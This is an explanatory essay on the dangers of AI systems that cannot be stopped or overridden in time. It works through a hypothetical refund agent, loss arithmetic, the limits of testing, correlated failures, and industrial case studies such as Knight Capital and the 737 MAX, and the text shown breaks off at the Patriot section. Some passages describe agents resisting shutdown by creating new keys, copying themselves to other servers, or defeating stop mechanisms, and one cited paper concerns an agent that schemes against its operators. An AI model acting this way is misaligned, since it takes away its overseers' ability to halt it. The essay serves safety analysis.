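# Why AI systems that cannot be stopped or overridden in real time are more dangerous

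## What does it mean to stop or override an AI system in real time?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly send payments, change files, steer vehicles and run equipment, and any of them can go wrong while doing so. Stopping such a system means ending or suspending what it is doing, whether a person or an automatic device triggers the stop. Overriding it means replacing one of its decisions or commands with a person's while the system keeps running. Journalists and legislators often use the term "kill switch" for a mechanism that quickly shuts down or cuts off an AI system. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares this mechanism with the emergency shutdown systems of refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions.

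In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI says that a factory has one big switch that shuts off every machine, but that for AI such a switch is "more of an aspiration than a reality". This is partly because an AI system has several parts, often with several owners, and people mean quite different things by stopping it.

### A refund agent, and the program that runs it

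Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools and accounts through software that turns its output into actions. This one reads a complaint, looks up the order, decides how much to refund and sends the money. One evening, customers discover that certain wording gets them a full refund on goods they never returned, and they tell their friends.

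Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe in *Regulating AI Agents* how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, at the Wall Street Journal's offices, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

The refund agent consists of a model and an agent program, and the difference between them matters for stopping it. The model is a trained network that takes in text and produces text. When it "issues a refund", it only produces a request, perhaps one line with an order number and a sum. The agent program is ordinary software that runs the model, holds its credentials (the passwords and digital keys to the payment account) and executes its requests. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that a model asked to send an email likewise only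 produces a request, and whether the email is sent depends on the program that holds the account. In a real deployment, several programs usually share the agent program's job.

So a stop doesn't have to act on the model. The shop can revoke the payment key, close the account or cut the connection. The model may go on producing refund requests, but no money moves. Perez argues that the same holds for output in which a model resists its own shutdown, since that output has no effect until a program executes it. This is reassuring only to the extent that the program's permissions are narrow. If the program is also allowed to create new keys or start other programs, the model's requests can affect far more than refunds, and revoking one key may not be enough. Engineers can stop an agent at several points, with different effects.

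### Words for intervening

People have many options short of pulling a plug, and the words for them overlap. In the refund agent they come to this:

| Action | What it does | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pause or suspend | Halts the work but keeps its place | The agent takes no new cases; open ones wait |
| Throttle | Slows the system down | The program lets through ten refunds an hour and no more |
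| Override | Puts a person's decision in place of the system's | A supervisor changes a $400 refund to $40 |
| Disengage | Takes the system out of the process without switching it off | The agent still drafts decisions, but the payment account no longer accepts them |
| Deactivate | Switches the system off | The program shuts down until someone restarts it |
| Roll back | Returns something to an earlier condition | The shop reinstalls last week's version, or reclaims money it has paid |
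| Switch to a fallback | Hands the work to something else | Staff, or a simple program with fixed rules, take over the queue |

Pausing, disengaging or deactivating an AI system stops it, while throttling lets the harm continue at a lower rate. An override corrects one decision without affecting the next. If an AI agent is paying out hundreds of refunds and a supervisor can only reverse them one at a time, the supervisor cannot really stop it. "Rolling back" is the most ambiguous of these terms because it can mean reinstalling an old version of the software, which does not recover money already paid out, or reclaiming the money, which does not change the agent.

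Official usage varies. NIST's *Manage*, part of the AI risk guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, groups together superseding, disengaging and deactivating, and explains superseding as bypassing. These terms can apply to a model, some components or the entire system, and removal can be temporary or permanent. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the US House of Representatives on July 23 as H.R. 9917 and still in committee in mid-September, describes a graded set of measures rather than a single switch. As introduced, it lists throttling, disabling or restricting a capability, suspending, shutting down, and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. Restricting a capability would suit the shop well, because the agent could go on answering questions about deliveries after losing the power to pay anyone.

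Whichever measure the shop picks, it also has to consider what condition the system will stop in. A safe state is the condition a system must reach for a stop to leave people no worse off. The European Union's AI Act requires that a person be able to interrupt a high-risk system so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". Gardhouse and colleagues record that the EU has postponed this duty to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Perez objects that the Act does not specify what counts as a safe state, which varies from system to system. For the refund agent, it might mean that no payment is half made, no customer is waiting for money that will never come, and someone has a list of the open cases. Merely ending the program may not achieve this, because a halted agent can leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent. In a chemical plant, an abrupt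 halt can itself release the heat and pressure that the running process was controlling.

### How soon is "real time"?

A stop works in real time if it comes soon enough to prevent or limit the harm in question, which may mean milliseconds or hours. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe the failure as a speed mismatch, in which harm arrives before the control system can react or, where a person is involved, before that person can understand and react. A car's fuel injection, for example, runs too fast for anyone to supervise, so its designers build the limits into the machinery.

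How quickly someone must stop the refund agent depends largely on how quickly the bank sends the money. If the shop's payments go out in one batch at midnight, a clerk who notices the trouble at 9 p.m. has three hours, and a stop at 11:30 still counts as real-time. If each refund reaches the customer's card at once, every minute of delay costs money. The shop has more time to act if it can claw back refunds for, say, a week. Manheim and Homewood give the example of bank fraud, which banks sometimes catch only after the event but early enough to reverse the transaction.

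The need to understand what the system is doing is easy to underrate. Each refund may look reasonable on its own. Perez describes an assistant that drifts beyond its task through a series of sensible-looking steps, none of which warrants a stop, so the trouble appears only when the steps are viewed together. A person can have a stop button within reach and hours to spare and still not press it, because nothing on the screen looks wrong yet.

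### Who is watching, and who can act

The shop can involve its staff in refunds in three ways. A clerk may approve each refund before the program sends it, which is usually called "human in the loop". The program may instead send refunds on its own while a clerk watches and can step in, which is "human on the loop". In the third arrangement, which Manheim and Homewood call "human-after-the-loop", staff have no role while refunds are being sent and review the records the next morning, if at all.

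If a clerk has to approve each refund, refunds wait while the clerk is at lunch, but if the clerk only watches, they still go out. Baum and Laux, whose taxonomy *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts, treat approving and watching as different in kind. The process can't produce any output without the approver, whereas the watcher stands outside the normal chain of events and can prevent, modify or override the output. One watching clerk can cover many cases, which is why *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) credits the arrangement with scale and efficiency. But safety then depends on the clerk noticing a problem and acting on it.

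Some writers use "in the loop" more loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies it to people who give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data, and points out that commercial agents now ask their own users for approval, making the customer a kind of overseer. A claim that a product has a human in the loop therefore conveys little by itself. Manheim and Homewood add that some approvers are only a formality, in systems not designed to take their judgment into account. A system can also have a stop without a live person watching it. The agent program could halt itself once the day's refunds pass a set total and only then call someone. Perez thinks this kind of arrangement is sometimes the safest.

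A person in one of these roles may or may not have any power. Manheim and Homewood separate oversight from control, starting from definitions in the management literature. These define control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight as monitoring what others do without doing it directly. A manager who can watch a live chart of refunds but cannot access the payment account has oversight without control. A spending limit written into the agent program is control, and it works with nobody watching. Oversight needs control to prevent harm, because an alarm is useless unless someone or something can act on it.

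The full scheme is more complicated than watching versus acting. It also sorts methods by timing and by level of management, and it counts live monitoring by a person who can intervene as "active oversight". Lawmakers mostly ignore the distinction between watching and acting. Human oversight under the EU AI Act covers monitoring for anomalies as well as intervening, reversing and overriding, so a company that promises "oversight" may mean that people can override the system or only that they can monitor it.

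### Four ways to be unstoppable

An AI system doesn't have to be especially clever to be unstoppable in practice. In the simplest case, nobody built a way to stop it. The shop's developers wrote a program that starts, runs and restarts itself after errors, but they never thought to add a pause.

Perhaps more often, a stop exists but is too slow or out of reach. Perez describes an agent that sells off an investor's portfolio faster than the investor can read the confirmations, and another that lets a connected oven overheat when the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account. The oven lacks what machine builders call an emergency stop, a control that a person can trigger with a single action and that overrides every other function. At the shop, the night clerk can see the refunds going out, but only the engineering manager, who is asleep, has the password.

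A stop can also halt one part of a system while others carry on. The shop may shut down its agent program while the payment company still has three hundred refunds in its queue and a second copy of the agent is serving the shop's other website. Large systems are harder to stop because, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports, they run across multiple computers and there is no single plug to pull. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told Hall that a local cutoff is probably trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") but that doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible. The company that made the model, the shop that deployed it and the firm that runs the servers can each stop a part, but in Perez's analysis none of them can stop the whole. Feldgoise and colleagues add that the party with technical control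 over a given cutoff may be neither the developer nor the owner of the system, and that broader cutoffs, such as disconnecting a data center rather than one chip, tend to cause more disruption.

Finally, the system may resist being stopped. A refund agent with wide permissions might request a new payment key before the old one expires, or start a copy of itself on another server. Perez observes that a train resists braking only through momentum, but a sufficiently capable agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat it. Researchers have produced such behaviour in controlled tests, which Perez takes as evidence that it is possible, not that it is common.

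### What a safety case is

Before the shop deploys the agent, someone should check whether its arrangements for stopping the agent are good enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Manheim and Homewood argue that developers and deployers should make such a case, because having a human in the loop does not show that anyone can supervise the system. For each method of supervision, they would have the company document which risks it addresses, when it operates, what the people involved do, what conditions it depends on, how it can fail and when someone will review it.

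For the refund agent, the central claim might be that the shop can never lose more than a certain sum before the payments stop. The evidence could include a test of the spending limit, timings from a drill in which the night clerk had to halt the agent, and a check that revoking the key stops the second copy. The argument holds only for the stated use. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety arrangements assume that a driver is present to take over in heavy rain. If its owner starts using it to transport unaccompanied children, the argument no longer holds, even though nothing in the car has changed.

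## Why does a missing or slow stop make failures worse?

A safety case for the refund agent has to put a figure on what the shop could lose before the payments stop. That figure depends on how long the agent goes on paying after something has gone wrong. The argument for a stop is about shortening that time:

1. Testing misses some faults, and a system that handles enough cases will sooner or later run into one of them.
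2. From then on the harm adds up until the system halts or there is nothing left to lose.
3. Halting the system sooner therefore makes the loss smaller.
4. Halting works without a diagnosis, so it limits the loss even from faults that nobody foresaw.

Most safeguards depend on knowing what causes a failure. A filter for fraudulent refund requests, for example, catches only wordings that somebody has thought of. A rule that halts the agent when refunds pass $10,000 in an hour works on any fault that makes the agent pay too much, including a fault in the filter. But someone or something still has to notice the loss, so a stop protects against unforeseen causes better than unforeseen kinds of damage. If the agent leaked customers' addresses, the refund total would look normal and the rule would not halt it.

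Stops seem to be rare in practice. Perez had two language models independently code some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. Nothing stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis. This figure doesn't measure how much harm a stop would have prevented. Some of the incidents involve deepfakes, for example, which keep circulating after the system that made them has halted.

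### How the loss adds up

If a fault does harm at a constant rate of r dollars per second, the loss is rT, where T is the time to halt, measured in seconds from the start of the fault until its harmful effects stop. Suppose the refund agent pays out $200 a second in wrong refunds. The same fault costs the shop $6,000 if the agent halts after 30 seconds, $540,000 if it takes 45 minutes, and $5.76 million if nobody acts for eight hours, as might happen overnight. The trading firm Knight Capital took roughly 45 minutes to halt its faulty software in 2012.

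The rate may also climb, because customers tell their friends. If the activity grows at rate g, the harm per second after a time t is r·e^(gt), and adding this up from the start of the fault until the halt gives a loss of

(r/g)(e^(gT) − 1).

When wrong refunds double every ten minutes, their growth rate g is ln 2 divided by ten minutes, or about 0.069 per minute. Their starting rate r is $12,000 a minute.

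| Time to halt | Loss at a constant $200 a second | Loss if the rate doubles every ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | $6,000 | about $6,100 |
| 10 minutes | $120,000 | about $173,000 |
| 35 minutes | $420,000 | about $1.8 million |
| 45 minutes | $540,000 | about $3.7 million |
| 8 hours | $5.76 million | The account is empty long before |

Growth hardly matters if the agent halts within 30 seconds. Later, each additional ten minutes costs more than all the time before it, so halting at 35 minutes instead of 45 saves nearly $2 million. This growth can't last, since the shop runs out of money or the fraud runs out of customers, so the formula describes only the early part of a failure, when a stop is worth most.

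T has four parts: detection, decision, action and run-down. Say the night clerk takes 30 minutes to notice the odd refunds and eight minutes to decide that they are wrong. Reaching the manager who has the password takes another five, and payments already in the queue keep going out for two more. A one-press stop button on the clerk's desk would remove most of the five minutes of action, saving about $60,000 of the $540,000 at the constant rate. An alarm that cut detection to one minute would save $348,000, so a shop that buys only the button misses most of the possible saving.

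A stop limits the harm from each fault but doesn't make faults less likely. If faults occur λ times a year and each causes a loss of rT, the expected yearly loss is λrT, and a stop reduces only T. For accidents, as opposed to harm that accumulates over time, *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (Bishop, 2013) gives the accident rate as the failure rate multiplied by the chance that a failure leads to an accident. A stop lowers that chance, though Bishop suggests that human intervention under stress may lower it only by about a factor of ten.

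A stop can make later failures rarer if engineers use the pause to repair the fault. Bishop models a fleet of aircraft whose operators ground every plane after a dangerous software failure while engineers attempt a fix. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a single fault causes 1/p failures on average over the life of the fleet, whatever the fault's failure rate. Bishop assumes a one-in-ten chance that a fix succeeds and a one-in-a-thousand chance that a failure causes an accident, which gives ten expected failures and 0.01 expected accidents. If the planes keep flying during the three months a fix takes, the upper bounds are 21 failures and 0.021 accidents.

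The grounded fleet's figures hold even if testing badly misjudged the failure rate. But they assume that repairs add no new faults, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability. The shop doesn't get the benefit of a repair if it halts the agent at midnight and restarts it unchanged at eight.

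### Why testing can't take the place of a stop

Suppose the shop runs its agent for 3,000 hours, about four months around the clock, and sees no failure. If the true rate were one failure per 1,000 hours, the chance of seeing none in that time would be e^(−3), or about 5%. So the shop can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one per 1,000 hours. An agent that ran all year at that rate would fail almost nine times.

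According to Ladkin (2015) in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, showing a rate below one failure in a given number of hours takes three times that many failure-free hours for 95% confidence, and 4.6 times for 99%. Drug-safety specialists use the same "rule of 3". *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that if none of n patients suffers a side effect, its risk could still be as high as 3/n.

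Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result. An observer who starts with no view of a program's reliability, then watches it run for t₀ hours without failure, should give it a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running another t hours without failure. After 3,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of failing within the next 3,000 hours and about a three-in-four chance of failing within a year. Stronger prior evidence would improve those odds, but it has to come from outside the test.

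Finding and fixing faults during testing helps less and less as the test goes on, because the common faults turn up early and the rare ones remain. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each showed up only once in 5,000 years of running. Ten thousand copies of such a system would run into each of those faults about twice a year.

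The reliability that aviation requires would take impractically long to test. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one test machine and 114 years with ten thousand.

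A refund agent is easier to test than a flight computer because the shop can feed it invented complaints much faster than real customers complain. Its testing is therefore better measured in cases than in hours. After 10,000 test refunds without an error, the true error rate could still be three in 10,000. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure probability by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. At that rate, a million refunds a year could include 300 wrong ones. The gap between testing and use is far wider for large AI services. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

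People who want a refund can also keep trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) points out that a record of zero failures is evidence about single attempts, while the risk in deployment comes from repeated ones. If each attempt to trick the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of a thousand attempts will work.

All these figures are valid only under conditions that are hard to meet. Two of the conditions Ladkin lists are that future inputs follow the same distribution as the test inputs and that testers caught every failure. In one of Ladkin's examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS, but when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that Anthropic's vending-machine agent had improved substantially in the company's own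 offices before it lost money at the Wall Street Journal's. With the refund agent, the failure itself changes the inputs, because customers repeat whatever wording works. A wrong refund that looks reasonable may also go into the test log as a success.

Better statistics can extend a test's results beyond the queries it included. Jones and colleagues sample many answers to each test query and estimate the probability that the query produces a specified bad behaviour, even when most of the answers are harmless. They then extrapolate from the riskiest queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is an advance on counting failures, and it could help a developer see that a model needs fixing before release. But someone has to specify the behaviour first, and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*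 (2026) cautions that such forecasts can be wrong when deployment includes a rare kind of input that was missing from the test set.

The objection that a well-tested system needs no stop has some merit, because a system can be safe even if no one can prove it. Bishop calculates that if aircraft software were only as reliable as testing can show, there would be about 500,000 fatal airliner accidents a year, but the actual figure was around 40 from all causes. Careful design evidently achieves more than tests can demonstrate, although people learned this only after the planes had flown.

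Suppose the refund agent fails only once in a hundred years. An eight-hour failure costs $5.76 million and a 30-second one costs $6,000, so a fast stop is still worth about $57,500 a year on average. Whether the shop should pay for it depends on the price, including the cost of false stops. It may well not be worth it for a system that can do little harm per hour, such as one that suggests product descriptions. The shop also has no practical way to know that its agent fails so rarely, because showing that at 95% confidence would take running it for about 300 years without a failure.

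### Copies that fail together

Now suppose fifty shops use the same refund agent. Because the shops run copies of one model, a wording that triggers a fault in one shop will probably trigger it in the others. The average loss over many years may be no higher than if the agents failed independently, but the losses come all at once instead of being spread out. Fifty agents together lose $10,000 a second, or $27 million in 45 minutes. Stopping the agents probably takes longer too, because the vendor's support staff have to help fifty shops at once. A shop also can't safely hand its queue to another copy of the model.

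*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes this common-mode failure, in which one weakness causes several systems to fail under similar conditions, from failure that spreads because one system depends on another. The two can occur together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes identical agents responding in step to the same information and passing shared errors through a network.

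In forecasting tasks, extra copies of a model add little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents built on the same model, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. By the standard formula N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation, ten such agents are worth about 1.4 independent ones. A market of ten honest agents was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less than the 70.2% of a single agent working alone. The correlation will differ for other tasks, such as paying refunds, but there is little reason to expect copies of a model to err independently when they all receive the same trick.

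Using different models helps, though less than one would hope. The correlation between different models in that study was 0.40, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions, though some of the models may have seen some of the answers in training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more correlated errors, so progress in AI may not fix the problem.

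Software engineers faced the problem of shared failures long before language models. Butler and Finelli describe the hope that three separately written programs could vote on each answer. If each program fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and found far more coincident failures than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so separately written programs still tend to fail on the same ones. In a newer experiment, cited in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), twelve AI models wrote programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among five of them improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures were independent.

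A shop might well set a second copy of the model to watch the first. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that a model tends to overlook the same weaknesses when it checks software as when it writes it. The watching copy may therefore accept the same fraudulent complaint as the copy that paid the refund. A plain counter that adds up refunds does not read complaints, so their wording cannot mislead it. Such a counter makes the stop independent, meaning that it does not rely on the system, or the shared parts, whose failure it guards against.

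### Where limits are worth more than a stop

The formula rT covers only harm that builds up gradually. But the agent might wire $2 million to a fraudster in one payment or email the customer database to a stranger. If a single act does harm H before anyone can respond, the total harm is H + rT, and even an instant stop would not reduce H.

Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. Perez notes that after an agent has sold an investor's portfolio, unwinding the trades is slow, costly and incomplete. In another of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity to its own computing, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent might take seconds, but the plants take days to come back, so nearly all of the time to halt is run-down, which a stop button cannot shorten.

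*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers an AI agent that writes code. Its operators promise to take it down if they confirm that it is scheming against them, but by then its code may already be in a product. The paper proposes holding every change until it has passed review. If operators discover the scheming only later, they trace everything the agent has contributed since its last clean baseline, pull it from every build and check it again.

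The refund shop can do much the same. It can hold each refund for an hour, so that a stop within the hour prevents the loss. It can require a clerk's approval above $500, which rules out the $2 million payment. If it keeps only $50,000 in the payout account and the bank allows no overdraft, the loss can't exceed $50,000, even if nobody is awake to stop the system.

A limit can also make a slow stop good enough. Perez compares this with a railway, where physics sets how long a train takes to brake, but a speed limit can keep that time short enough for the danger. If the shop can bear a loss of $50,000 and needs 45 minutes to halt the agent, the agent must be limited to paying out no more than about $18 a second.

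For acts that are fast and irreversible, limits like these protect better than any stop. They work best when the shop can name the dangerous action in advance, such as paying, deleting or sending. Sienicki and Sienicki give the example of read-only access to a database, which prevents the AI from changing the data directly. Harm can still occur if people or other systems act on what the AI produces, for example if an agent that can't send money persuades a clerk to send it.

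Limits do less to prevent damage that builds up from many small, ordinary, permitted actions. The shop still needs someone or something to notice the pattern and halt the agent. Tight limits can also delay legitimate business. In the week after Christmas, genuine refunds might use up the $50,000 before noon, and later customers would have to wait.

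## What happened when trading systems, aircraft, weapons and cars could not be stopped in time?

Most of the best-documented cases in which people could not stop a system in time involve not AI but conventional automation, software that follows rules engineers wrote by hand. These include Knight Capital's order router, the selling program in the 2010 flash crash, the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software and the Patriot missile system. Waymo's driverless cars, which rely on trained models, are the exception. The older cases are still informative because official investigators reconstructed them almost second by second. If anything, an AI system would be harder to diagnose. Even with hand-written rules they could read, Knight's engineers couldn't find the fault while the router was running.

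### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the failure to a mistake in installing new software. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

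The eighth server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once activated it, so Power Peg started up when flagged orders reached that server on the morning of 1 August. A counter had once stopped the function from buying or selling when a customer's order was complete, but Knight's engineers moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function. Without it, the server kept sending orders after customers' orders were complete.

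In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions, or about $170,000 for every second the router ran. Other investors were affected too, since the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

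Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it misbehaved. Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened, but the screen they were watching didn't show the account's limit, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

The account's limit was $2 million, but no software enforced it. If the unwanted positions built up evenly, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic cutoff at the limit would have tripped almost at once. Knight knew how to build one, because one of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

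The technology team had no instruction to disconnect the router first, so they tried to diagnose the fault while the router kept trading, even though they could have disconnected it without a diagnosis. At one point they rolled back the new code on the seven servers where it was working properly. This made things worse because the flagged orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The staff also had a chance to catch the problem before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

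### A rule was already in force

SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, had applied to Knight for more than a year. It requires brokers to have automatic controls that block erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders that would exceed preset capital limits. It also requires a yearly review, which the chief executive must certify.

Knight's compliance department had decided that the firm satisfied the rule. According to the SEC, the department's assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 a different Knight system had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but didn't ask whether others could also send bad orders. The chief executive then signed a certificate that, because of a drafting error, stated only that Knight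 had "processes" to comply.

The SEC (2013) settled the case, its first enforcement action under the rule, for $12 million. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings, and no court tested them. Still, the case suggests that a legal duty to have controls offers little protection if the firm checks only the controls it already has.

Since January 2018, European Union law has explicitly required firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality". RTS 6, a technical standard under the securities law MiFID II, says a firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders, on any or all of the exchanges it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from, which Knight's staff couldn't work out that morning.

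Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have saved Knight by itself. Its bad orders were executing almost as fast as the router sent them, so there was little to cancel, and the router would have kept sending more. Two other requirements in RTS 6 fit the case better. Alerts must come within five seconds of the event that triggers them, and a trading system must disable itself after a preset number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. The second requirement resembles the counter that Knight moved in 2005.

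### The pause that worked, 6 May 2010

Two years before Knight's losses, an automatic stop helped end a crash. The stop applied to trading in the E-Mini, a contract for betting on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The E-Mini trades on an exchange owned by CME Group. Staff of the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated jointly and reported their findings in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

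On an afternoon when traders were already nervous, a fund manager used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of these contracts. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This rule created a feedback loop. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and resold them, often to each other, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program sold about 35,000 contracts in the thirteen minutes to 2:45 p.m.

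At 2:45:28 the price dropped 12.75 points, a little over 1%, in about half a second. CME Group told regulators that this triggered its Stop Logic, which paused trading for five seconds. Many investors leave standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and each sale can push the price down to the next investor's level. The exchange had built Stop Logic to interrupt this kind of cascade. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, explains that traders can use the pause to submit new orders to match against the ones waiting to sell. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then climbed more than 40 points.

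Nobody had to notice the fall or decide anything for the Stop Logic to trigger. It didn't even halt the selling program, which kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, FOW reports.

The pause covered only one market. Shares and funds on the stock exchanges went through their own crisis from about 2:45. According to the joint investigation, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from the shares' prices minutes earlier, and some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges had to cancel these trades afterwards.

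CME Group (2010) credits the pause with "ultimately leading to the market rally", though an exchange has an interest in praising its own safeguard. Buyers might have returned anyway, but the fall ended at the pause, almost to the second, and the regulators describe the same sequence. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short if traders were reacting to important news. A longer pause would have done little more harm, because a futures market is safe when it stops for a few seconds.

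### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months because their crews could not permanently stop a piece of software called MCAS, or stopped it too late. MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) to push the nose down whenever a sensor showed that the aircraft was pointing too high. It was conventional automation with a few fixed rules, and it relied on one sensor at a time although the aircraft had two.

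On Lion Air Flight 610, on 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The 2019 final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee describes how MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots could interrupt it with electric trim switches under their thumbs, but if the sensor reading was still high, MCAS started again five seconds after they let go. The captain countered it more than twenty times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose shorter corrections were not enough to offset it. The aircraft hit the sea within twelve minutes of take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

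The thumb switches could only override the system, but a pair of cut-out switches between the seats could stop it by disconnecting the stabiliser's electric motor. Another crew had stopped it this way the previous evening, when the same aircraft had the same fault, and landed safely in Jakarta.

Flight 610's crew had little reason to think of using the cutout switches. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so they didn't know it existed. Their checklist for a runaway stabiliser described continuous movement, but this stabiliser kept stopping and starting. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column had also halted automatic nose-down movement, but Boeing had bypassed that feature so that MCAS could work. Meanwhile, one control column shook continuously to warn of a stall, and the instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes.

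Boeing had relied on the pilots as the safeguard in its safety assessment. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in its 2020 report that the company assumed they would react to an unwanted activation within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested reactions to the stabiliser's movement without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

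After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the US aviation regulator told airlines about the cut-out switches. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 had the same trouble and did use them. By then MCAS had tilted the stabiliser a long way, and the aircraft was flying very fast. With the motor disconnected, the pilots had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand, but the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn. On the MAX the cut-out also disabled the thumb switches, which were the easiest means of recovery. The flight data suggest that the crew turned the motor back on to use the thumb switches. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

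Investigators still disagree about how much the Ethiopian crew contributed to the crash. In comments on Ethiopia's final report in 2022 and 2023, the American and French accident boards accepted that MCAS had caused the dive but criticised the report for neglecting the crew's handling of speed and thrust. Even if they are right, a way of stopping the system is a weak safeguard if it works only when the pilots have also managed their speed well.

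US regulators grounded the MAX for twenty months. The version of MCAS that returned to service compares both sensors, acts only once each time the reading goes too high, and can't push the nose down further than the pilots can correct by pulling on the column. Boeing's main remedy was to limit what the software could do, so that crews depend less on stopping it.

### Patriot missiles, March and April 2003

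During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. A Patriot battery's computer tracks objects by radar and classifies them with hand-written rules. Depending on the mode, it recommends a launch to the crew or launches by itself.

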